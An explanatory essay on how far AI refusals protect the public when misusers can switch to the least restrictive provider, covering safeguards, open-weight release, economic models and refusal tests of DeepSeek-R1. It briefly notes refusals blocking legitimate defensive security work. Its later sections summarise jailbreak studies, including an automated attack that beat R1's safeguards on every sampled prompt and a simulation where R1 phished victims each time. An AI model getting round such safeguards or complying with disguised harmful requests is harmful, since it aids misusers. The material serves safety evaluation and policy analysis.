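# The least restrictive AI developer and the limits of refusals

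## What the claim says and how AI safeguards work

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to turn down requests that could help someone do serious harm. For example, a model should decline to help a user make a nerve agent. Refusal here means a model's trained tendency to decline requests it judges harmful. It is the safeguard that ordinary users are most likely to encounter.

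One argument about this practice holds that refusals protect the public only as well as the most permissive developer of a comparable model does, because people can go to another provider if one refuses them. A model is comparable if it can give the same practical help with the task in question, whatever its overall ranking. A model a year behind the best may be comparable for writing a fraudulent email but far from comparable for work on a pathogen, so the argument has to be made separately for each task. Among the developers whose models are good enough for a task, the least restrictive provider is the one that puts the fewest obstacles in a misuser's way. The protection that this provider gives is called the safeguard floor.

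### Why a refusal counts as a barrier

The case for refusals starts from the fact that few people have both the desire to cause mass casualties and the training to do it. A capable model could supply the skill to those who have only the desire, unless it refuses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, several developers released new models with additional safeguards after they could not rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons.

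The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this worry in general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could not keep this secret for long, and once many people knew it, some would use it out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly themselves the "apocalyptic residual". In his terms, a technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability when it is so destructive and so easy to use that these few people make devastation extremely likely. He defines devastation as at least 15 per cent of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

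The definition assumes today's world, which Bostrom describes as a "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop every small group in their territory from acting, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely.

Ease and destructiveness trade off against each other in this scheme. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. Most cities would probably survive if the project produced one bulky, low-yield nuclear device, but he expects civilization to last only a few years if it produced a biological agent that kills billions after a single release. The argument about refusals relies on the biological case. If a hundred groups want help with such a project and ninety-nine meet a refusal they cannot get around, the outcome still depends on the hundredth.

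Such technology may not exist in the real world. Bostrom calls his hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, and warned against building policy around very unlikely extreme cases. His doubt is about the size of the danger and doesn't affect the argument that users can switch providers. If he is right, a low floor does less harm to the public than Bostrom's examples suggest, and strict refusals also prevent less harm.

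### Safeguards inside the model

A language model first learns from an enormous body of text, which gives it knowledge but little tendency to withhold it. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on human feedback. In the main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, favoring refusals when a request is dangerous, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of output they rate highly.

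Developers next use adversarial training. They write or collect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer what it would otherwise refuse, and train the model to handle them properly. They can only train against failures they have examples of, so attackers keep finding new weaknesses, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a "cat and mouse" game. Attacks succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate.

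OpenAI traditionally trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). This works well against openly malicious prompts but badly where the intent is hidden, especially in biology and cybersecurity, where a student and an attacker may ask the same question. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone asking for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, who may be preparing a holiday show or building explosives. With GPT-5, in August 2025, the company moved to training that judges the safety of the answer, so that a model can help in general terms while leaving out the dangerous detail. For the argument about the least restrictive developer, this makes "strict" and "permissive" matters of degree, because two providers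 may both answer a question but differ in how much a misuser could do with the reply.

Filtering training data is a less familiar safeguard than refusals. A model that never saw hazardous material has less to reveal, whether or not it refuses. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) rates filtering among the most durable defences now available. However, it does not stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplies, and researchers do not yet know which training texts produce which abilities.

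Refusal training and data filtering are model-level safeguards. Both are built into the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, so anyone who copies the weights also copies the safeguards.

### Safeguards around the model

People use a hosted model through a website or programming interface that its provider controls. The provider therefore has a second set of tools, system-level safeguards, which operate around the model.

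Filters are separate programs that screen what users send and what the model returns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates them very effective at reducing misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Monitoring extends beyond a single exchange. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated tools, including classifiers, blocklists and reasoning models, that look for signs of prohibited activity. The company assesses the accounts and conversations these tools flag, and it can revoke a user's access.

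Account checks let a provider be more permissive with people it has vetted than with strangers. For example, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme gives legitimate security experts more capable and more permissive models, in graduated tiers. Such differences within one company make "the most permissive developer" harder to identify. For misuse, the relevant measure is how permissive a developer is towards people it has no reason to trust.

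For chemical and biological weapons, a risk report by Anthropic lists several such layers: real-time classifiers, monitoring after the fact, access controls, threat intelligence, rapid response, a bug bounty programme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, and security for the model's weights. Weight security is needed because a thief who took the weights would escape all the other safeguards.

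Besides refusing a request, a provider that monitors its service can connect that request with others from the same account and share what it learns. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. The report covers only misuse that Anthropic caught, so it cannot show how much went unnoticed. Still, a would-be attacker who tries a monitored service first risks exposure, even if a less careful service would have answered at once.

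### What a download leaves behind

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Most people loosely call these models "open source", though their developers seldom publish the training data or code. Downloading a model affects each safeguard differently.

| Safeguard | Level | After download |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Model | Comes with the weights, but users can remove it |
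| Filtering of training data | Model | Comes with the weights and is harder to reverse; users can still supply the missing information |
| Input and output filters | System | Gone, unless whoever runs the copy adds new ones |
| Account and identity checks | System | Gone, with the same exception |
| Monitoring and bans | System | Gone; the developer cannot see who uses the copy or for what |
| Later fixes | System | Reach only the users who choose to install them |

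Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that itself publishes weights. They nevertheless concede that identity checks, limits on inputs and outputs, and oversight of deployment all depend on the developer's control of the interface, which the developer gives up by releasing the weights. The main remaining safeguard is safety training, which does not reliably survive modification of the model.

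Few people have the skill to modify a large model, but a professional team can strip out the safeguards and publish the altered copy for ordinary users to download. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, which discusses a benchmark of terrorist misuse, reports that open-weight models altered in this way have almost no guardrails. Hardware is a greater obstacle than skill. The largest open-weight models need substantial computing power, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger at the frontier to come chiefly from well-resourced actors. However, people can partly overcome this obstacle by running such models on rented cloud machines.

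Nobody can recall a released open-weight model either. Hosting platforms can remove a dangerous model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual misusers, but people who look can still find copies elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that the misuse of open-weight models is a shared international concern, because both the files and the risks cross borders easily.

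Open release can still be worthwhile. It lets outsiders inspect a model, lets hospitals and firms keep sensitive data on their own machines, and lets researchers with small budgets build on expensive work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous.

### Two kinds of permissive provider

A developer can lower the floor by hosting a model with few restrictions, or by publishing weights. The two have different consequences.

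A permissive host can still add filters, close accounts, keep records and respond to regulators. If it tightens its rules, the floor rises, at least until users find the next most permissive service. A developer that publishes its model's weights may have trained the model to refuse as firmly as any other, and may guard its own website well, but the floor then depends on what other people can modify the model to do. The developer can't withdraw weights it has already published, though it can withhold its next model. Bostrom made a similar distinction for biology when he suggested that a few closely monitored companies could sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that private buyers would not own the machines.

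A developer can take precautions before publishing a model's weights. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then opened wider access through an interface, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This is the company's account of its own conduct. Some hosted services let customers train the model further, which can override its safeguards too, so hosting a model doesn't guarantee that its safeguards will hold.

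DeepSeek-R1 made the argument pressing in January 2025. It was a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in steps before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks, and anyone could download it for free. Its developer, a start-up in Hangzhou, was not one of the few companies that had shaped safeguard practice until then.

The supply of substitutes has grown since. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes a varied group of Chinese developers that publish the weights of capable models, including Baidu, which had previously kept its models closed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* puts Z.AI's GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading American models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes a case that roughly fits the argument. One developer evaluated the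 risks of an open-weight model before publishing it, and within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. They may have privately judged their models safe, but outsiders had no way to check.

### A strong claim and a weak one

People who make this argument can mean two things by it, and the evidence bears on them differently.

The strong claim is that once a permissive provider offers a comparable model, refusals by other providers achieve nothing. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, comes close to this claim in an interview with Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, published in September 2026. Stoica argues that because capable models are freely available, restrictions on American developers are unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious actors elsewhere. Hall also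 reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, turned to a Chinese open-weight model after commercial American models refused to analyse malicious code from a break-in. Hugging Face was using the model for defence, but an attacker who is refused can also switch to a more permissive model.

The weak claim is that refusals do some good, but the least restrictive provider limits how much. A strict developer can stop people who give up, do not know where else to go, or lack the means to run another model, but becoming stricter will not stop anyone able and willing to use the least restrictive provider.

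Suppose a hundred people ask a strict model for harmful help. After it refuses, eighty give up and twenty get the help elsewhere. The strong claim is then false because the refusals stopped eighty people, but the weak claim is true because making the model stricter would not stop the other twenty. If the harm is fraud, the refusals have prevented most of it, but if it is Bostrom's biological agent, twenty people with working help may be as bad as a hundred.

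How many people fall into each group is an empirical question, but there is reason to think the first group is not empty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, even from a model they have downloaded, and identifies highly motivated users as the concern. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the benefits and drawbacks of open release, also accepts that removable safeguards can deter opportunistic users. But it notes that the same safeguards make defensive work harder, so their net effect can be positive or negative.

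Developers can also use this argument to defend their own releases by appealing to marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. When a model with weak safeguards is already available, another permissive release adds little risk, and its developer can truthfully say so. Yet small additions can accumulate, as both the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Tse and colleagues warn. If every developer judges its release against a previous one that weakened safeguards slightly, safeguards can weaken a great deal without anyone taking a large step.

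## The argument in theory, and where it breaks down

### Weakest-link goods

Economists call something a public good when everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped provide it. They traditionally assumed that contributions to such a good add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, and under the best-shot rule it gets as much as its largest contributor provides. If x_i is what member i contributes and X is what everyone gets, the weakest-link rule is X = min x_i.

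If each landowner on a low-lying island maintains one stretch of a dyke, the sea comes in over the lowest stretch, and an owner who builds higher than the neighbours gains nothing. Barrett applies this idea to states in *Why cooperate?* (2007), where weakest links are global public goods that depend on the states that contribute the least. Disease eradication is an example, since a disease that still circulates in one country can return to the others. Refusals fit the same pattern if a misuser can choose freely among several models capable of the task. The model that is easiest to get past then determines how well the public is protected.

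Hirshleifer's theory predicts that communities underprovide weakest-link goods less than they underprovide ordinary public goods, because nobody can slack and rely on the others to make up the difference. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule, as the theory predicts.

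The optimism carries over to AI only if the least careful developer also has something to lose. The economist Hal Varian shows why in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, using a model of system security. Each party weighs the value of a working system against the cost of its own effort, and has a level of effort it would not exceed even if everyone else did. A party that sees others below its preferred level matches them, because any further effort would be wasted. Without coordination, the group can therefore reach at most the level preferred by the party with the lowest benefit-cost ratio. A developer that loses customers with every refusal and bears little of the harm its model does elsewhere has a very low ratio.

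In Varian's model, the number of parties makes no difference if they are all alike. If their costs differ, reliability falls as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include a party with very high costs. The other parties match that party's low effort, which also explains why a strict developer might relax its safeguards after a rival does. Several companies' written policies allow for this.

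The weakest contributor may be unable, rather than unwilling, to do more, as happened with smallpox. Barrett (2007) writes in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that theory suggests free riding should not have threatened eradication, but some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate the disease and needed help from others. Paying for that help was difficult even though the worldwide benefits exceeded the costs by more than 400 to 1. By the same logic, a careful AI developer might protect the public more by helping a careless one than by making its own model more restrictive.

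### The minimum formula

The dyke has to be adapted in one respect, because not every model is good enough for every task. Suppose provider i has a model of capability c_i and puts an obstacle r_i in a misuser's way, measured as the hours of work needed to get past its safeguards. For a task that needs capability T, the safeguard floor is

floor(T) = the smallest r_i among providers with c_i ≥ T.

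In a hypothetical market with three providers, A has a capability of 100 and an obstacle of 200 hours, B has a capability of 80 and an obstacle of 20 hours, and C has a capability of 70 and an obstacle of 1 hour.

| Capability the task needs | Models good enough | Floor | Floor if A doubles its obstacle | Floor if C raises its obstacle to 50 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A, B, C | 1 hour | 1 hour | 20 hours |
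| 75 | A, B | 20 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| 90 | A | 200 hours | 400 hours | 200 hours |

A's extra effort helps only with the task that nobody else's model can do. C's extra effort helps a great deal with the easiest task, but only until its obstacle reaches B's 20 hours, after which misusers go to B. C can also lower the floor without changing its safeguards, since improving its model from 70 to 80 drops the floor for the middle task from 20 hours to 1. No model can do a task that needs 105, so the public relies on the limits of the technology for that task rather than on refusals.

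For an open-weight model, c_i is the capability that a skilled team can draw out by training the model further. Tse and colleagues recommend assessing open releases on this basis rather than on how the model behaves as released. The obstacle for the misuser is either tricking the released model or getting a copy without safeguards, whichever is easier.

### What happens as developers multiply

Varian's parties choose low effort because it suits them. A group of entirely well-meaning developers can end up with a low floor too, simply because they disagree. Suppose each of N developers has an independent probability p of being permissive. The chance that all of them are strict is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one is permissive is

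P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.1, this is 41 per cent for 5 developers and 88 per cent for 20.

The formula comes from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine several unselfish agents who can each take some step alone, and who want to take it only if it would do more good than harm. The agents' estimates of its value are unbiased but have random errors. If the step is in fact harmful, the most optimistic agent may still judge it worthwhile and go ahead. In one example, the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With only four agents, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is then about half.

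The same mathematics applies when a result requires everyone to take part, so one agent can spoil it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse god Baldr, who could leave the underworld only if every object in the world wept for him. One giantess did not weep, so he remained there. Withholding dangerous help is similar because it works only if every capable provider does it.

The weakest part of the formula for AI is its assumption that developers decide independently. They read the same research, hire from one another and answer to some of the same governments. If they all made the same decision, the chance of having a permissive developer would stay at 10 per cent however many there were. Competition, however, raises the chance of permissiveness, because one permissive developer may draw customers from the rest and make them more permissive too. The 10 per cent figure also doesn't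 apply to a developer whose policy is to publish its weights.

N should also count only developers whose models can do the task. A LessWrong post, *marginal risk is bs*, puts the number of frontier developers at three to ten. With p still at 0.1, the chance is between 27 and 65 per cent. More developers have models that can do an easier task, so the chance is higher.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position should become more reluctant to act alone, for example by requiring a higher estimated value before going ahead. If true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, the best threshold is 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four, compared with zero for a single agent. A critical reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, notes that they concede the historical record does not clearly support such a principle. A related objection follows from the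 model itself. When a step is beneficial, having many independent agents helps because one of them will probably take it even if others are too cautious. A permissive developer may therefore be correcting an unnecessary refusal, such as one that blocks defensive security work.

### What the strong claim has to assume

People who want dangerous help have to know where to find the least restrictive developer and think it worth the trouble, whereas water finds the lowest stretch of a dyke by itself.

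*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out what must be true for a company to lower its safeguards to a rival's level without adding to misuse. Williams and colleagues assume that the two models are equally capable. Misusers would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The brief considers the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

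The strong claim, that refusals achieve nothing once a permissive alternative exists, is true only if all of these conditions and some others hold. The weak claim, that the least restrictive provider limits how much refusals can achieve, depends on fewer conditions.

| Assumption | Strong claim | Weak claim |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who meets a refusal switches | Needs it | Needs only some people to switch |
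| The permissive model is good enough for the task | Needs it | Needs it |
| Combining models brings no advantage | Needs it | Needs it in part, since a strict provider may hold a missing piece |
| Strict providers catch nobody | Needs it | Survives without it, as a claim about refusals alone |
| Help that comes later does just as much harm | Needs it | Survives without it, but applies only once the permissive model is available |

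If 1,000 people are refused and 70 per cent of them switch to a less restrictive model, the refusals have stopped 300. That is worthwhile against fraud but may achieve very little against a pathogen. Suppose ten people want to release one and each has an independent 70 per cent chance of switching. The chance that all ten give up is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. The real chance is probably even lower, since people determined enough to attempt mass murder are presumably more persistent than the average person who is refused.

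Switching takes effort, which the minimum formula leaves out. Suppose someone who already uses A would need 5 hours to get started with B, and 50 hours to download C and set it up on rented hardware. For the easiest task, this person needs 200 hours with A, 25 with B or 51 with C. The minimum is now 25 hours, through B, instead of the 1 hour the formula gave, even though C has weaker safeguards. Raising A's obstacle above 25 hours would still add no protection. Williams and colleagues expect switching to be easy in most cases, but think that moving from a closed model to an open one could be relatively hard. They also point out that misusers may stay with a famous model because they don't know that a more dangerous one exists.

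Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, allows for such in-between cases with a formula that ranks contributions from smallest to largest and multiplies each by a weight. The weakest-link rule puts all the weight on the smallest. Suppose instead that, for the easiest task, 70 per cent of misusers find C, 20 per cent know only of B and 10 per cent know only of A. The average obstacle is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 200, or 24.7 hours. If A doubles its obstacle, the average rises to 44.7 hours, but 70 per cent of misusers still need only one hour. Such an average would be a poor guide where a single success could be catastrophic.

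**Weaker models.** Both claims assume that the permissive model is comparably capable, so they may not apply to a task while that model is too far behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated in February that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. The gap on a particular dangerous task may differ and has to be measured separately. The protection lasts only as long as the gap, so A's 200 hours protect the hardest task until a permissive provider reaches a capability of 90. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that the difference in dangerous capability between a model with and without its safeguards widens as models grow, so stripping the safeguards from a larger open-weight model may release more of that capability.

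**Combining models.** The formula assumes that one model does the whole task. Suppose the task that needs 90 has a difficult step that looks innocent and an easy step that is plainly harmful. A might help with the difficult step without refusing, and C would do the easy one after an hour's work. The floor for the whole task is then about 1 hour instead of 200, so refusals protect less than the formula implies.

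But combinations also give strict developers a reason to stay strict. If two models have different strengths, a misuser who has the permissive one may still need the strict one for part of a project. Refusing to help with that part can stop the project, which contradicts the strong claim and is an exception to the weak one. To do this, the strict developer has to recognise which innocent-looking requests matter, and refusals based on the wording of a single message will often miss them.

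Measuring obstacles in hours leaves out the risk of getting caught. Suppose a hosted service has a 5 per cent chance of noticing each dangerous attempt, independently of the others. A misuser who makes 20 attempts there before switching to an unmonitored model has a 64 per cent chance of being noticed at least once. People who already know of an unmonitored model will go straight to it, so detection probably works best against the less informed.

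It also works better for some misuses than for others. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of searching software for security flaws. Both defenders and attackers do this, so a provider that can see every request may still be unable to tell which users are dangerous.

**Delay.** If a strict developer reaches a dangerous capability eight months before any permissive one, its refusals delay access to it by eight months. That could be long enough to fix many software flaws but would be far too short to develop and stockpile a new vaccine. For biological attacks, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, early detection networks and stockpiles of medicines, though it finds little concrete evidence about how well such measures work against AI-related risks. Tse and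 colleagues argue that defences have to spread faster than open-weight models improve and reach people who would misuse them. Refusals can slow defence as well as misuse, since defenders sometimes need the same help.

Some harms don't involve anyone looking for a permissive provider, as when a person asks a chatbot about a symptom and gets dangerous advice. Williams and colleagues expect such accidents to increase with the number of people exposed, so each developer that improves its safeguards protects its own users whatever its rivals do. Protection against these harms is closer to an ordinary public good, in which contributions add up, and neither claim applies.

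### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists, into a method for assessing open models. The analyst first specifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then establishes how large the risk already is without open models and what defences exist. After that, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

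Kapoor and colleagues applied these six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies could still be right, but they could not show an increase in risk on their own. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models could be adapted to depict a specific person and made the work much easier for non-experts. Their judgement on software flaws concerns the models of early 2024, and they expected such judgements to change as models and defences developed.

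Measuring risk this way makes sense because, without a baseline, an analyst could blame a model for supplying information that anyone can find in a library. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says marginal risk is usually the better measure where AI worsens an existing danger, provided that the increase is stated in absolute terms. A 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

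In the invented example, a release adds risk to the extent that it lowers the floor for some task. A fourth provider, D, with the same capability and obstacle as C, would not change the current floor for any task, so D could truthfully say that its release had no marginal effect. But C could then say the same about keeping its own safeguards weak, because misusers would switch to D if C alone became stricter. If both raised their obstacles to 20 hours, the floor for the easiest task would rise from 1 hour to 20. The two developers are therefore jointly responsible for the low floor, even though each is right about its own contribution.

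Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who became ill after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

A second difficulty arises when the baseline moves. Suppose the floor for a task is 200 hours, and each release lowers it by 10 per cent from the previous one, a drop everyone considers acceptable. After 20 releases the floor is about 24 hours, even though each assessment was accurate. If the developers had compared every release with the original 200 hours, they would have seen the floor fall below half that by the seventh release.

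*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates the two kinds of comparison. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and the paper recommends that developers state it clearly. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, rejecting comparisons with a developer's own previous open-weight release as a "slippery slope". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines could let total risk rise undetected across the industry.

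Safeguards can also fall suddenly. Williams and colleagues argue that if companies measure themselves against their competitors, the least responsible one effectively sets the standard, and a single defection could lead many others to lower their safeguards at once. Expectations alone might start this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that if companies include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will. *marginal risk is bs* objects that one company's share of the total risk is hardly negligible if the total is unacceptable, since with only three to ten frontier developers that share may be a third or a tenth.

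A fixed baseline avoids the gradual slide. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that fixed standards offer consistency and clear benchmarks but could hold a developer back if others proceed with weaker safeguards. In the example, a fixed rule might stop a careful developer from releasing a model even though its rivals had already lowered the floor and the release would not lower it further.

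## Refusal tests of DeepSeek-R1

In the weeks after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, several teams measured how readily it would help with harmful requests. Each team gave a fixed list of these requests to R1 and rival models, then calculated each model's compliance rate, the share of requests it answered. Later models have replaced R1, but the results are still worth examining because R1 was both capable and free to download, and because its published compliance rates range from 0 to 100 per cent.

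### Disguised requests

The best-known figure comes from Cisco, an American network equipment company, and the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful tasks in areas such as cybercrime and misinformation. A program searched for a jailbreak for each prompt, and people helped to verify the ones it found. The program succeeded on all 50 prompts with R1. *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) reports a 26 per cent success rate with o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1.

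Other models also did poorly in Cisco's tests. The attacks succeeded 96 per cent of the time against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 86 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 405B was also open-weight, so people could already download a large model with almost no resistance to this kind of attack. R1's release mattered more because the model was nearly as capable as o1.

With only 50 prompts, the two-prompt difference between R1 and Llama could easily be chance. The gap between R1 and o1-preview is unlikely to be chance, although o1-preview's true rate might be anywhere between about 16 and 40 per cent. The assessment cost less than $50, or under a dollar per request. It came closer than any other test of R1 to measuring the obstacle a misuser faces, though the dollar figure doesn't account for the skill needed to write such a program.

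Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have weakened the model's safeguards. Cisco's test couldn't establish this, because the finished models it compared differed in many other ways. Cisco sells security products for AI, and it used the results to recommend that businesses buy outside protection.

Other teams found that R1 did about as badly as other open-weight models against disguised requests. For *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) had R1 write disguises for harmful requests, then tried them on four models. R1 gave harmful answers to 72.5 per cent of the disguised requests. The rate was 66 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier model without step-by-step reasoning, 73 per cent for Google's small Gemma-2-9B and 76 per cent for Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B. For *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues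 (2025) used 810 disguised requests from an existing collection. R1 failed on 74 per cent, the lowest rate among the four open-weight models they tested, compared with 57 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini. In some cases R1 identified the danger in its reasoning and gave a fairly safe reply.

### Plain requests

Answers to plain requests matter more for the safeguard floor, because a misuser who needs no jailbreak faces hardly any obstacle. Marjanović and colleagues gave the same four models 200 HarmBench requests without disguising them. The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama-Guard, a model Meta trained to recognise unsafe text, classified as harmful.

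| Category | R1 | V3 | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 58.8 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 14.7 |
| Chemical and biological weapons, and drugs | 46.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| Cybercrime | 42.5 | 35.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 |
| Illegal activity | 12.1 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| General harm | 9.5 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| Harassment | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| All requests | 30.0 | 18.0 | 0.5 | 13.5 |

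Judging from the percentages, the chemical and biological category held 28 requests, of which R1 answered 13 harmfully and V3 one. DeepSeek built both models on the same base, so the later training must account for the difference. Marjanović and colleagues think R1 had little safety training, and they suggest that training in reasoning may itself make a model less safe. Gemma refused nearly all the harmful requests, but that is little evidence about the floor for difficult tasks, because a small model can't replace a large one for those tasks.

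Zhou and colleagues compared R1 with o3-mini, a closer rival because it is also a reasoning model, and used GPT-4o as the grader. On 5,694 prompts drawn from government regulations and company policies, R1 responded safely 51.6 per cent of the time and o3-mini 70.1 per cent. The gap was far wider in cybersecurity. R1 responded safely to 7.4 per cent of 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, and o3-mini to 80.9 per cent. In 200 simulated conversations where the model was assigned to phish a victim, R1 attacked every time and o3-mini 5 per cent of the time. The broad averages therefore understate how much the two models differ on requests for help with hacking.

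*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025) also compared the two models, using 1,260 unsafe prompts that a tool generated in equal numbers across 14 topics, six writing styles and five forms of persuasion. GPT-3.5 graded the answers, and the researchers checked by hand every answer it labelled unsafe or could not classify. They confirmed 151 unsafe answers from R1 (12 per cent) and 15 from o3-mini (1.2 per cent). Those from R1 tended to be detailed and clearly unsafe, while many of o3-mini's were borderline.

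This tenfold difference comes from an uneven comparison. The full R1 was too big for the team's server, so they ran a 70-billion-parameter "distilled" version, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. They ran it without a filter, whereas OpenAI's filter blocked 565 of the prompts (44.8 per cent), apparently before they reached o3-mini, and the team counted these as safe. If o3-mini had failed on the blocked prompts as often as on the rest, its failure rate would have been about 2.2 per cent, still less than a fifth of R1's.

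*Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the telecoms company China Unicom, reports the result that looks best for R1. It compared R1 with V3 and a range of other Chinese models. None of R1's answers scored as harmful, though it refused 67.6 per cent of the risky questions, compared with 77.7 per cent for the best model. The questions covered only two areas, and R1 refused 94 per cent of those about violations of values but just 32 per cent of those about discrimination.

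The benchmark follows a Chinese government standard for AI services, and its definition of risk differs from HarmBench's. One question in a separate multiple-choice part is whether posting evidence that a disputed reef belongs to the Philippines counts as inciting secession. Zhang and colleagues also reproduce, as a failure, an answer in which R1 suggested ways to bring about age discrimination through culture. That seems inconsistent with the score of zero, so their measure of harm must be narrow.

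### The website and the download

DeepSeek's own paper on the model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports separate results for R1 alone and for R1 behind the "risk control system" on DeepSeek's official service. This system checks each user message against a list of keywords. When it finds a match, it sends the conversation and a set of safety standards to DeepSeek-V3, then uses V3's review to decide whether to retract the exchange.

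For the main test, DeepSeek's staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, making 1,120 in all. GPT-4o sorted the answers into safe, unsafe and refused, and its labels matched those of human judges on more than 95 per cent of a sample. DeepSeek then combined the questions with a collection of jailbreaks and ran the test again. All figures are percentages.

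| Model | Unsafe, plain | Refused, plain | Unsafe, disguised | Refused, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 | 57.3 |

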